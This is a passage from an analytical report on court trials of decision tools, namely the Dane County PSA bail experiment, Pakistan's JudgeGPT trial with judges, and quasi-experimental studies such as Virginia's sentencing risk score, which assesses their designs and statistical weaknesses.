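Without the sheet, Hanson's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases, or 30.1 percent. With it, the two differed in 232 of 948 cases, or 24.5 percent. Hanson therefore agreed with the PSA about 75 percent of the time with the sheet, but would have agreed about 70 percent of the time without it. The sheet raised agreement by a net 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

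When the PSA recommended cash bail, Hanson required it more often with the sheet (52 percent of cases) than without it (43 percent). When the PSA recommended a signature bond, he required cash less often with the sheet (11 percent) than without it (15 percent). These shifts almost cancelled out, and overall he gave signature bonds to 74 percent of people with the sheet and 75 percent without it.

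The final data show the same pattern. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the second highest, Danser and colleagues report that signature bonds fell from 58 percent of cases without the PSA to 45 percent with it. Low cash bail of up to $500 made up for most of that drop, rising from 19 to 30 percent, while higher cash bail barely changed, from 23 to 25 percent.

Greiner and colleagues also found, in the first year's data, that bail types and amounts varied much less in cases with the sheet. A court that wanted only consistency could count the PSA as a success. But the comparison is mostly between one commissioner's own decisions with and without the sheet, so it provides little evidence about whether the sheet would make different judges' decisions more alike.

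### Crime, missed court dates and jail

The changed decisions did not lead to different outcomes. In the final data, 28 percent of people in the PSA half committed a new crime before their case ended, against 27 percent in the other half. Danser and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

The trial could have missed a small effect on new crime. The 1,891 interim cases were around 40 percent of the total, which implies about 4,700 cases. With that many, the margin of error on the difference in new crime is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the PSA might have reduced new crime by as much as 1.5 points or raised it by as much as 3.5. The trial does rule out anything close to the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York, which were reductions in crime of up to a quarter.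 A fall of that size here would have taken new crime from 27 percent to about 20.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the cancellation formula to test whether Hanson's decisions were more accurate when he had the sheet. They found no significant change in his overall error rate, false negatives or false positives, either for everyone together or separately by race and sex.

They call these estimates relatively precise, but the largest possible gain was also small. If the sheet only moved Hanson towards its recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. If every change had corrected a mistake, his error rate would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points. A simple comparison of 1,891 cases has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall that large. Adjusting for defendants' records narrows this margin somewhat. The interim data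 are good evidence against a large improvement or harm, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

The researchers also looked for the kinds of case in which the sheet would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the missed-court and new-crime scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Compared with never showing the PSA, that rule lowered the estimated error rate by 1 percentage point. The researchers used the same small data set to find the rule and to estimate its effect, so a county would need to test it on new cases before relying on it.

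### The PSA or a language model deciding alone

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone. Researchers have the PSA's recommendation in every case, so they can work out what decisions would have resulted from following it, but they can only put bounds on how often those decisions would have been wrong.

In 195 of the cases without the sheet, the PSA recommended cash bail but Hanson gave a signature bond, so the court knows how those people behaved. Suppose that 60 of them committed a new crime. Following the PSA would have corrected 60 false negatives and created 135 false positives, a net increase of 75 errors. In another 89 cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond but Hanson required cash, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 were harmless, following the PSA would also have removed 89 errors, for a total of 14 fewer than Hanson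 made. If none were harmless, it would have added 89 errors, for a total of 164 more than Hanson made. Out of 943 cases, the PSA's error rate would be between 1.5 percentage points lower and 17.4 points higher than Hanson's. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by also using the cases in which Hanson saw the sheet.

With the real outcomes, the PSA alone would have produced a substantially larger share of false positives than Hanson did without it, but the share of false negatives did not clearly differ. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while he required it in about 25 percent. Which of them did better depends on *ℓ*, which was tested at values from 0.01 to 100. For new crime, Hanson was clearly better when a needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ended in crime. At lower values, neither was clearly better. For violent crime,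 the 2024 version of the paper reports that he did better at any value from 0.35 up, which includes weighting the two errors equally.

The comparison may even be a little unfair to Hanson. Wisconsin law allows cash bail only in the amount needed to make sure the defendant comes back to court, and in practice the commissioners thought mainly about the next court date. Grading him on new crime holds him to an aim the law gives him little room to pursue. The 2024 version also graded him on missed court dates, and the results were similar.

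Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama3, an open language model. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA, told it that it was a judge in Dane County, and asked it to weigh the risk of needless jailing against the risks of missed court dates and new crime. Llama3 was also harsher than Hanson and produced substantially more false positives in every group of defendants. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama3 is several generations old and was given a dozen facts about each person, while Hanson had the police affidavit and heard from two lawyers.

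### Why outcomes stayed the same

Danser and colleagues give two likely explanations for the lack of any effect, but are certain of neither. One is that the PSA could not sort people well by risk in Dane County. The other is that bail did little to change how people behaved.

As evidence that the scores predicted weakly, they cite people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. Those with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores, and the new-crime and violence results were similar. But commissioners tended to set stricter terms for people with high scores, and if those terms worked, they would have hidden a real difference in risk. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County*, a 2025 validation study, also found that the missed-court score did not distinguish between people at higher and lower risk of missing court,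 although the new-crime score did a fair job.

A useful score could also have failed to help because it gave Hanson little new information. He had the charges and the affidavit, could search the state's court records from his desk, and said that the PSA used most of the factors he already considered important. His decisions matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time even when he could not see it.

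The bail explanation uses three categories of defendant that Kosuke Imai and colleagues applied to this trial in 2023. "Safe" people will not commit a crime or miss a court date whatever the commissioner decides, "risky" people will do so whatever he decides, and "preventable" people will do so only if he is lenient. A bail decision can reduce crime or missed court dates only among preventable people, who Danser and colleagues estimate make up about 5 percent of those arrested in Dane County. Nobody can observe the same person under both a lenient and a strict decision, so this estimate needs stronger assumptions than the cancellation formula.

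If the 5 percent figure is right, the PSA had almost no room to reduce crime. At the rates in the interim table, showing the sheet in 10,000 hearings would move about 300 people from signature bonds to cash bail and 220 the other way. If cash bail would keep 5 percent of each group from offending, showing the sheet would stop 15 people from offending and lead another 11 to offend. The net reduction of 4 people in 10,000 hearings would be too small to detect in any trial a court could run.

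But the bail explanation can't account for the whole result. A judge who assessed risk better would score better on Ben-Michael and colleagues' error measure even if cash bail changed nobody's behaviour, and Hanson's score did not measurably improve with the sheet. This suggests that the sheet predicted risk poorly or repeated what he already knew, although the interim data don't rule out a small gain.

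The bail explanation also doesn't account for why people spent as many days in jail as before. Someone who cannot pay cash bail goes home sooner with a signature bond, whether or not bail affects his behaviour. More likely, the sheet made Hanson stricter with some people and more lenient with about as many others. A framework that recommended cash bail less often might have reduced jail days, and if bail really affects the behaviour of so few people, it could have done so with little extra crime.

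### One commissioner and his memory

The trial had thousands of defendants, but Hanson made nearly all the decisions. Random assignment shows how the sheet affected his decisions in Dane County, but more hearings before him would not show how it would affect another judge's. A judge who followed every recommendation would have set cash bail more often than Hanson did, while the sheet would have had no effect on a judge who ignored it. Hanson also liked the tool and had experience using it, and he worked in a county where both sides had a lawyer at every hearing.

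Hanson may have applied what he learned from the PSA to cases where he didn't see it. He told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing part of what it would have shown. If so, the PSA influenced some of the decisions he made without it, and the trial understates its effect. Repeat arrests made this more likely, because the court assigned each case separately and Hanson might remember a person's PSA from an earlier case. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first-arrest cases to limit that problem, but this can't remove what he had learned about the PSA in general. One check would be whether his unaided decisions moved closer to the PSA's recommendations over the 30 months.

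A trial can avoid this kind of learning by randomly assigning judges instead of cases, so that some judges never see the tool. Dane County could not have run such a trial, which needs many judges because two groups of three could differ a good deal by chance.

The same Harvard group set up sister trials in two Iowa counties in 2018. Polk County assigned cases by booking number. Linn County assigned people by an identification number, so someone arrested three times would be in the same half of the trial each time. This prevents a judge from remembering a defendant's score when handling a later case without one, but the judge can still learn how the score works. In December 2018, Griffin and colleagues published early figures at the request of the foundation that had paid for the PSA. They warned readers not to rely on the figures because only some of the cases had finished, and quick cases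 probably involved lighter charges and shorter records than slow ones.

They found no credible evidence that the PSA had raised or lowered crime, missed court dates or jailing. The planned two years of assignment and two years of follow-up should have ended around 2022, but no final results from Iowa appear to be public. In January 2024 Danser and colleagues were still checking whether their two explanations held in other places.

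A study in North Carolina is relevant to the bail explanation, though it did not assign cases at random. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County released more people after it adopted the PSA, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. One would expect this result if bail changes few people's behaviour. But the county introduced other reforms with the PSA, and they may have kept those rates down.

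### The objection that randomising cases is unfair

Two men with the same record and a new-crime score of 5 could come before the commissioner on the same afternoon, one with an even case number and the other with an odd one. On the final figures, the man with the even number would be 13 percentage points more likely to face cash bail, only because of his case number. If he couldn't pay, he would stay in jail. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and a defendant in custody is in a poor position to object. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county told defendants that they were in the study, which is not the same as asking for their consent.

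The usual defence of randomising, in courts as in medicine, is that if nobody knows whether people do better with the intervention or without it, the trial does not knowingly give either group the worse deal. A county that adopts the score for everybody exposes twice as many defendants to the same risk and learns less about its effects. D. James Greiner, who directs the Harvard lab, made a similar argument in the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). He said that well-meant reforms sometimes do harm and that "the only way to know is to test, credibly, what works".

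One difficulty with this defence is that Hanson, who made the decisions, believed that the PSA improved them. When a researcher asked him in 2019 what he would say if it turned out to have no effect, he answered, "I'd be astonished." On his own view, he was withholding something useful from half of the defendants. But the defence depends on the evidence rather than on one official's confidence, and in 2017 no randomised trial had tested the PSA. The results support this point, because his confidence was a poor guide to what the trial would find. The county was confident too, and from January 2020 it used the PSA in all eligible cases without waiting for the results.

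The objection is also weaker because the man with the odd number might have been treated unequally even without a trial. Bail can already depend on which magistrate happens to hear the case, as in Harris County. A trial adds another element of chance, but this one is recorded, and the record can help later defendants. In Dane County, the commissioner also kept full power to decide each case under the same law, with or without the sheet.

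Uncertainty would not justify a trial that withheld something the law entitles a defendant to, such as a lawyer, or one that continued after early results showed one group spending far longer in jail. A court should set a stopping rule before the study begins and assign someone outside the courtroom to check the results against it.

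## Randomly giving judges a language-model assistant: the Pakistan trial

In Dane County, one commissioner made nearly all the decisions, whereas researchers in Pakistan gave a language-model assistant called JudgeGPT (unrelated to Ferrari and colleagues' paper of the same name) to more than a thousand trial judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report that judges used the assistant far more if they were also trained in it, and that districts with more trained judges closed more cases. The first finding is fairly secure, but the evidence for the second, which made the headlines, is much weaker.

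Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, most of them in trial courts, so its judges had good reason to want help. The researchers were testing their own tool, which they built with the Federal Judicial Academy, the body that trains the country's judges.

### How JudgeGPT finds and cites cases

JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant text and a language model writes an answer from it. The researchers first loaded 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. They cut each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and overlapped neighbouring passages slightly to preserve context.

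When a judge types a question, the system chooses search terms and ranks passages with BM25, a standard formula that scores passages higher when they contain the search terms, especially rare ones. The system adds the ten highest-scoring passages to the question, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes an answer with footnotes that open the source passages. The model has hidden instructions to cite only cases the search supplied.

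Like other tools that draw on a legal database, JudgeGPT is less likely than a plain chatbot to invent cases but can still misreport real ones. A keyword search can also miss a leading case that uses different words. Elliott Ash argues in an IEEE Spectrum article, reposted by Telkom University, that attaching a model to a search tool does more to prevent invented cases than making the model more intelligent. The trial can't test this, because the researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT's answers were wrong.

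### Two lotteries

Mehmood and colleagues describe a single random division of 1,559 judges from 118 districts into three groups. They gave 1,197 judges JudgeGPT and a course on using it, 180 judges JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 judges the general course alone. The trial's design document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), shows that there were in fact two lotteries, held eight months apart among different volunteers:

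| Judges | Lottery | Access to JudgeGPT from | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | February 2024 | March 2024 | Targeted |
| 492 | February 2024 | September 2024 | Targeted |
| 218 | October 2024 | February 2025 | Targeted |
| 180 | October 2024 | February 2025 | General |
| 182 | October 2024 | No access | General |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with homework and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The control group took a general course of the same length that did not teach them to use JudgeGPT, so a difference between the groups is not simply the effect of attending six evening lectures with the academy.

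The 979 judges in the first lottery had no chance of being assigned to either general-course group. Comparing all 1,197 targeted judges with the 182 control judges therefore mixes the effect of JudgeGPT with differences between early and late volunteers. Early volunteers rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.7 on a 10-point scale, compared with about 6.2 for late volunteers, and used online legal resources more.

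Two comparisons are fully random. One is between the 487 judges who started in March 2024 and the 492 who waited until September, but Mehmood and colleagues don't report judges' own outcomes for it. The other is among the 218, 180 and 182 judges in the second lottery, for whom they report survey answers.

The survey results depend on which groups are compared. Among all 1,197 targeted judges, the share who call themselves frequent users of generative AI is 13 percentage points higher than in the control group. Within the second lottery, the estimate is 8 points with a standard error of 7, so it could be due to chance, and it is close to the 7-point estimate for judges who had JudgeGPT with the general course. This comparison is a weak test, though, partly because 71 of the 218 targeted judges did not complete a required survey and so never received an account.

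### How much judges used it

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times each and sent about 212 prompts. Those with the general course logged in about 10 times and sent about 25 prompts. The control judges had no accounts.

Some of the gap arose because the first batch had access for almost a year longer than the general-course judges. But over their first 40 weeks of access, judges with targeted training still logged in more often, nearly 60 times compared with about 20 for the others, and sent more than 200 prompts compared with fewer than 50.

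Homework explains another part of the gap, because the targeted course set assignments that required AI. Active users averaged 76 prompts each in March 2024, when the first course began, and 26 in August. But a fourfold difference after 40 weeks is probably too large for homework and keener volunteers to explain entirely, so it is reasonable to conclude that training made judges use the tool more.

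That use did not last for most of them. Of 1,531 account holders, not all of them judges, 692 logged in at least once in March 2025, the peak month, and 234 did in May 2026. Mehmood and colleagues don't explain the decline. Judges may have found the tool less useful than they had hoped, or they may have moved to newer commercial chatbots. The difference matters to a court because judges who switched could be getting just as much AI help from tools the court doesn't monitor.

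### What judges asked it to do

The researchers had a language model classify the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. The model read only the judges' prompts. It could give each conversation several task labels, such as translation or finding precedents, but only one intention label, which described the role the judge seemed to be giving the AI.

Judges most often asked general legal questions, which made up about 40 percent of the average judge's conversations. They also used the assistant to improve text they had already written (17 percent), produce new text (15 percent) and find cases or statutes (12 percent). In about 8 percent of conversations, the judge asked how to decide a particular case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

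More than half of the judges' use of the AI was to search for information. In a little under a fifth, the judge had already decided and wanted the AI to carry out a specified task, such as correcting the grammar of an order. In about another fifth, which the researchers call substantive AI delegation, the judge provided little beyond the facts and asked the AI to choose the result, supply the reasons or write the opinion.

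The line between the last two categories is hard to draw. Under the classifier's instructions, "Write a judgment for this case", with only facts attached, counts as delegation, while "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" counts as a task the judge has fully specified. But in the second case the AI would still have to supply the reasons for the acquittal. Counting such requests as delegation would raise the share above a fifth. Mehmood and colleagues don't report that human readers checked these labels, and the logs can't show whether a judge followed the advice, rewrote it or ignored it.

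Judges given targeted training used JudgeGPT relatively more for improving and summarising text, and relatively less for general legal questions, than judges given the general course. The targeted training had recommended the first two uses and warned about the third, because models are more likely to invent an answer when a question isn't tied to a particular law or document. It also seems to have led judges to make more requests in which they had already decided the result.

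According to the IEEE Spectrum article, training lowered the share of prompts in which judges inappropriately delegated work, but it probably did not lower the number. If a trained judge delegated substantive work in a fifth of their 212 prompts, that would be about 42 prompts, more than the 25 that a judge with the general course sent in total. A court that trains its judges should therefore track the number of such prompts per judge as well as their share.

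### Did districts close more cases?

The researchers tested whether case closures rose more in districts where a larger share of judges had started with JudgeGPT in March 2024. They compared districts rather than individual judges because Pakistan's published court statistics give closures only by district. The data run from 2021 to 2024, so they cover only one year after the launch.

In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

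*Y*(*d*, *t*) = *β* × *S*(*d*) × *P*(*t*) + *a*(*d*) + *b*(*t*) + *controls* + *error*.

*Y*(*d*, *t*) is the number of cases that district *d* closed in year *t*. *S*(*d*) is the share of the district's judges who were in the first batch, and *P*(*t*) is 1 in 2024 and 0 in earlier years. The term *a*(*d*) accounts for lasting differences between districts, such as size, and *b*(*t*) for changes that add the same number of closures in every district in a given year. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. *β* is the estimated number of extra cases a district would close in 2024 if all of its judges, rather than none, were in the first batch.

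The estimate of *β* is 9,239, with a standard error of 600. In the district with median exposure, 20 percent of judges were in the first batch, so the estimated gain is 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 cases a year. That is 6.3 percent of the 29,201 cases the average district closes.

The same gain of 1,848 cases is only 0.034 standard deviations, because districts differ so much in size that the standard deviation of yearly closures is about 53,900. The percentage is easier to interpret, but it also depends on the base. Half of the yearly district totals are below about 11,700, and 1,848 extra cases would be a 16 percent rise for a district of that size.

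One reason to doubt the estimate is that the lottery decided which volunteers started first but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Suppose districts A and B have 20 judges each. In A, 16 volunteer and 8 start in March, while in B, 4 volunteer and 2 start in March. The share of judges who start in March is 40 percent in A and 10 percent in B, mainly because more of A's judges volunteered. If A also had a senior judge who was already pushing to clear old cases, the estimate could include the effect of his work as well as JudgeGPT's. It would be fairer to compare districts with the same number of volunteers, where only the lottery made the shares differ. The reported controls don't include the number of volunteers.

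The year was also unusual because closures nationwide rose by 50 percent, from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. If every district's closures rose by half, a district that used to close 10,000 cases would gain 5,000 and one that used to close 100,000 would gain 50,000. The year term subtracts the same number from both, so the larger district would still show a larger increase. If larger districts also had higher recorded exposure, this alone could produce a positive *β*. Analysing percentage changes would reduce the problem, but the reported regressions all use the number of closures, sometimes rescaled.

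The data or the table summarising them also seems to contain a mistake. Mehmood and colleagues define exposure as a share, which cannot be above 1, but their summary table gives it a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. With 487 first-batch judges and an average of 20 judges in each of 118 districts, the overall share should be about 0.2. The estimate may be unaffected if only the table is wrong, but if the regression used the same numbers, a few districts with impossible values could largely determine *β*.

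The implied gain per judge is also hard to believe. Dividing 9,239 by the average of 20 judges gives 462 extra cases a year for each trained judge, a rise of about a third. Those judges sent little more than 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, including some for homework. Each prompt to JudgeGPT would have had to lead to about two extra closed cases. That could happen if a judge reused a template from one prompt many times, but most conversations were requests for information.

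The researchers ran several checks that support at least the direction of the result. The estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time, and they found only small differences in the years before the launch. It was also positive when they replaced the share of trained judges with the logarithm of their number, but with all the controls included it was only about twice its standard error, compared with 15 times in the main version. Trained judges didn't report longer hours or heavier workloads, so overwork is an unlikely explanation for any gain.

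JudgeGPT may well have helped judges close more cases, but the size of the effect is unknown. The 6.3 percent figure is not a sound basis for planning court staffing until the researchers explain the impossible shares and compare districts with similar numbers of volunteers.

The same caution applies to the widely quoted saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent. The calculation assumes that each judge with JudgeGPT closes a third more cases, so eight judges could do the work of ten. It compares two judges' salaries, about $24,600 a year, with $624 for running the tool. It leaves out the cost of developing and maintaining JudgeGPT, and nobody observed a court that needed fewer judges. Mehmood and colleagues call the figure a benchmark for the value of the extra capacity, not a saving that courts have made.

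### Appeals and written opinions

Faster work would not be an improvement if the rulings got worse. Appeals, which are at best an indirect sign of quality, barely changed. The estimated fall at median exposure is about 0.17 appeals per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19.4. Chance could explain a fall of that size (*p* = 0.08), and the *p*-value rises to 0.46 under the strictest of the researchers' corrections for testing several outcomes. The estimate also comes from the same district comparison as the one for closures, so it has the same weaknesses. Reversals by the High Courts would be more informative, but they can take years.

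The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the courses. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared each judge's earlier opinions with later ones, without labels showing which were which. It picked the later opinion as better in 59 percent of pairs from judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training, and in 42 percent of pairs from the control group.

To check the model's grades, two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73.0 percent of the time and with the model 70.6 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The model's grades therefore reflected some of the same qualities as the lawyers' grades, about as reliably as a second lawyer's would. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model agreed with them in 75.9 percent of pairs.

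This makes the model a usable grader, but it doesn't show whether JudgeGPT improved the opinions. The 59 percent figure comes from 259 judges, about a sixth of those in the trial. To estimate the effect of using the tool, the researchers used each judge's assigned group as a stand-in for use, but in this small sample the group only weakly predicted use. A test designed for weak predictors gives *p* = 0.19, so the opinions provide little evidence of a difference between the groups.

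The control group's 42 percent is also odd. If nothing had changed and ties were rare, the model should have preferred the later opinion about half the time. So roughly half of the gap between 59 and 42 percent comes from control judges' later opinions looking worse than their earlier ones, and there is no obvious reason why a course on law and technology would have that effect.

The result may partly reflect how the researchers collected the opinions. The judges themselves submitted them as part of their courses, and a judge who has just spent three weeks learning to polish drafts with AI may submit a polished draft. An AI detector classified 15 percent of the text in control judges' opinions as AI-generated and estimated about 9 percentage points more for judges with targeted training. (Such opinions may later enter the databases that legal AI tools search.) GPT-5-mini may also favour prose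 that resembles its own. The lawyers' agreement with the model in each group could have revealed such a preference, but Mehmood and colleagues report it only for all the pairs together.

The opinions changed little in length or readability. The estimated number of statutes and precedents cited was lower in both groups with JudgeGPT, and the difference was statistically significant on the test for weak predictors (*p* = 0.04). Fewer citations could mean tighter writing or thinner legal support, and nobody checked whether the citations were correct. A separate analysis using GPT-5-mini found no clear change in language biased against women or in favour of Islam, but its margins of error allow for effects in either direction.

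The effect of giving judges the tool without targeted training is even less certain. According to the ethics appendix, access alone may reduce the quality of opinions. In the main results, the estimated effect is an improvement, but the margin of error is too wide to support either claim.

### Departures from the registered plan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Ash and Mehmood, 2024), the original registration, described a simpler trial with about 800 judges, half starting in early 2024 and half about eight months later. Demand for the tool then led the judiciary to ask for a second round of recruitment, and the researchers added the two general-course groups. These groups improved the trial by making it possible to separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of learning to use it.

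Two other changes weaken the results. The academy was supposed to supply a random sample of 50 judgments per judge from before its training and 50 from after, which would have stopped judges from choosing their best work. Mehmood and colleagues explain that trial-court judgments in Pakistan are not systematically digitised, so they used the ones that judges submitted.

The researchers registered the number of cases closed, now the headline result, as a secondary outcome to study "if and when it becomes available". The main outcomes were attendance, use of the tool, the quality of judgments and judges' opinions of AI. Reporting a secondary outcome is legitimate, and this one comes from official records that the researchers didn't control. But the registration didn't specify how to convert individual assignments into district shares, so the researchers had more freedom in this analysis than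 in a comparison of the groups.

The registered plan also called for comparing judges within the same court. In that analysis, the estimated effect of targeted training on frequent use of AI was still about 10 percentage points, but the standard error was also 10 points. The main survey results are therefore less robust than their small *p*-values suggest. An appendix table meant to show that judges who answered the follow-up survey were similar across the groups adds to the uncertainty, because it covers only 286 people, compared with 1,070 in the main survey analysis. Of those 286, 5 had JudgeGPT with the general course.

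### What the trial can tell other courts

David Autor, an MIT economist who was not involved in the research, told IEEE Spectrum that the productivity gain was credible though not overwhelming, and would probably grow as more judges used the tool. He was also impressed that the researchers had managed a large experiment in a high-stakes public service. That praise is deserved, but the problems with the district data are a reason to be less confident than he is in the estimated gain. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, accepted that the judges handled more cases more quickly but thought it unclear whether the quality of justice had improved, and the evidence on appeals and opinions supports his doubt.

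Careful tests of justice technology are still scarce, as Tashea (2026) notes in *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*. Mehmood and colleagues describe their trial as the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. For now, courts elsewhere have little to compare the trial's results with.

All the judges in the trial had volunteered. They made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges, but the other half may be less willing to learn the tool or attend evening lectures. A court that makes its assistant compulsory should expect lower use than in this trial, at least at first.

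Many judges in the control group also used AI. In the first survey, only about a quarter of all the judges knew any language model well enough to list it, but 55 percent of control judges later called themselves frequent users of generative AI. They had no JudgeGPT accounts, so they presumably used commercial chatbots. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026) reports that lower courts had informally used tools such as ChatGPT as early as 2023. The judge-level results therefore measure the effect of adding JudgeGPT and the training that came with it to the AI judges already used, which is probably smaller than the effect of AI compared with none.

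The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* suggests that the productivity gains are probably a lower bound, because today's reasoning models write better and make up less than GPT-4. Newer models should be better assistants, but judges without a court's own tool can use them too, so the tool's advantage could shrink even as it improves. Better drafts may also tempt judges to check less, and the trial did not measure how carefully they checked.

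If the courts still have records of the cases each judge closed between March and September 2024, the researchers could compare the 487 judges who had JudgeGPT with the 492 who were waiting for it. The comparison would be fair because a lottery decided who got the tool first, and it wouldn't need district shares. More years of district statistics won't fix the main weakness, because by 2025 all 979 early volunteers had the tool and no randomly chosen group was still waiting for it.

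## Learning from court rollouts without random assignment

Most courts give a tool to all their judges on the same day, without a lottery like those in Dane County and Pakistan. Researchers then have to estimate what would have happened in the same court in the same year without the tool. These studies are called quasi-experiments, and each relies on an assumption that data can support or weaken but can't prove.

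### Before and after

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants in the year before they get a risk score and 680 of 1,000 in the year after. A before-and-after comparison attributes the rise of 8 percentage points to the score by assuming that judges would otherwise have kept releasing 60 percent. If the state abolished cash bail for minor charges in the same month judges got the score, the new law may account for some or all of the rise, and more cases from the same court won't separate the two causes.

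Researchers can adjust for an existing trend. If the release rate had already been rising by 3 points a year, they would expect it to reach 63 percent without the score, and would attribute only the 5 points above that to the score. But this adjustment wouldn't account for a new law that also changed the release rate.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, introduced the PSA together with other reforms in 2014, so the rise in releases that followed can't be attributed to the PSA alone. MDRC found that guilty pleas and convictions fell, perhaps because people waiting at home don't have to plead guilty to get out of jail.

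Most of the changes in release conditions happened at a step before staff had completed the PSA report, so MDRC concluded that the information in it could have had at most a small effect on the conditions judges set. Someone who saw only the county's yearly totals could easily have called the PSA a success. Mecklenburg had also used a different risk instrument before 2014, so even a clean comparison would have been between two instruments rather than between a score and no score.

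### Adding a comparison group

Suppose a neighbouring county has no score, and its release rate rises from 55 to 60 percent over the same two years. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the neighbour's change from the first county's:

(68 − 60) − (60 − 55) = 3 percentage points.

The counties can start at different levels, but the design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the score the first county's rate would also have risen by 5 points. A statewide bail reform that raises both rates equally cancels out. But if the reform covers only minor charges and the first county has more of them, it might add 8 points there and 5 in the neighboring county, which would produce the whole 3-point "effect" by itself.

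Researchers usually check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. This check is useful, but it can't rule out a shock that occurs when the tool is introduced and affects one county more than the other. The district analysis in the Pakistan trial used a variant of this design, measuring treatment as the share of judges trained rather than as a yes or no.

### Just above and just below a cut-off

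Many instruments trigger a recommendation at a particular score. Suppose staff recommend probation for anyone who scores 9 or less, and judges jail 54 percent of people who score 8, 55 percent of those who score 9, 62 percent of those who score 10 and 63 percent of those who score 11. The jail rate rises by 1 percentage point with each extra point of risk, except between 9 and 10, where it rises by 7. In this design, called regression discontinuity, the additional 6 percentage points are the estimated effect of the recommendation.

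It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. This assumption fails if the officer who fills in the form takes a point off the scores of people he feels sorry for, or if a drug treatment programme uses the same threshold.

The result also applies only to people near the cut-off, and it doesn't measure the tool's total effect. Suppose judges jailed 66 percent of people before they had the score. Afterwards, they jail 60 percent of those recommended for probation and 72 percent of an equally large group without that recommendation. The 12-point difference makes the recommendation seem to matter a great deal, but the overall share of people jailed is still 66 percent.

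A date can also serve as the cut-off. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked into a Texas jail just before and just after a risk-score policy began. A short gap leaves little time for crime or staffing to change. But if a bail reform began on the same day, the comparison could not separate its effect from the policy's. The method also measures only the policy's immediate effect.

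### Virginia's sentencing score

In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whom its sentencing guidelines would normally send to jail or prison. The legislature wanted to divert the least risky quarter of these offenders. If someone scored below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative could be probation or another sentence outside jail, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the normal sentence and the alternative both counted as within them, so a judge could ignore the tick without giving a reason.

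In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac combined a cut-off design with difference-in-differences to study the results. They conclude that the score changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Many of the details here come from their 2019 working paper of the same name. Most of the sentences followed guilty pleas, so the effects Stevenson and Doleac attribute to judges include those of prosecutors who saw the score while negotiating.

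People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. People on the two sides had similar ages, criminal records and recommended sentences, so there was no sign that staff had manipulated the scores. Sentences also changed far from the cut-off, rising by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and falling by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

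Judges still used their discretion freely, diverting only 44 percent of the people the score recommended for diversion and 16 percent of the others.

To estimate the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentences for people eligible for the score with changes for people who were not. The published version's main sample has 64,675 cases sentenced between mid-2000 and mid-2004. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports estimated increases of 1.0 percentage point in the chance of incarceration (standard error 0.8) and about 4 percent in sentences (standard error 2.3). Judges seem to have reacted to a missing tick as well as to a tick, as in the invented court that kept jailing 66 percent.

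The parallel trends assumption is fairly believable here. Eligible and ineligible cases followed similar paths before 2002, and the number and mix of eligible cases didn't change in a way that suggests prosecutors were charging people differently. Virginia's sentencing commission also keeps a record of every policy change. The only one that coincided with the score's introduction was easier access to juvenile records, which applied to all cases.

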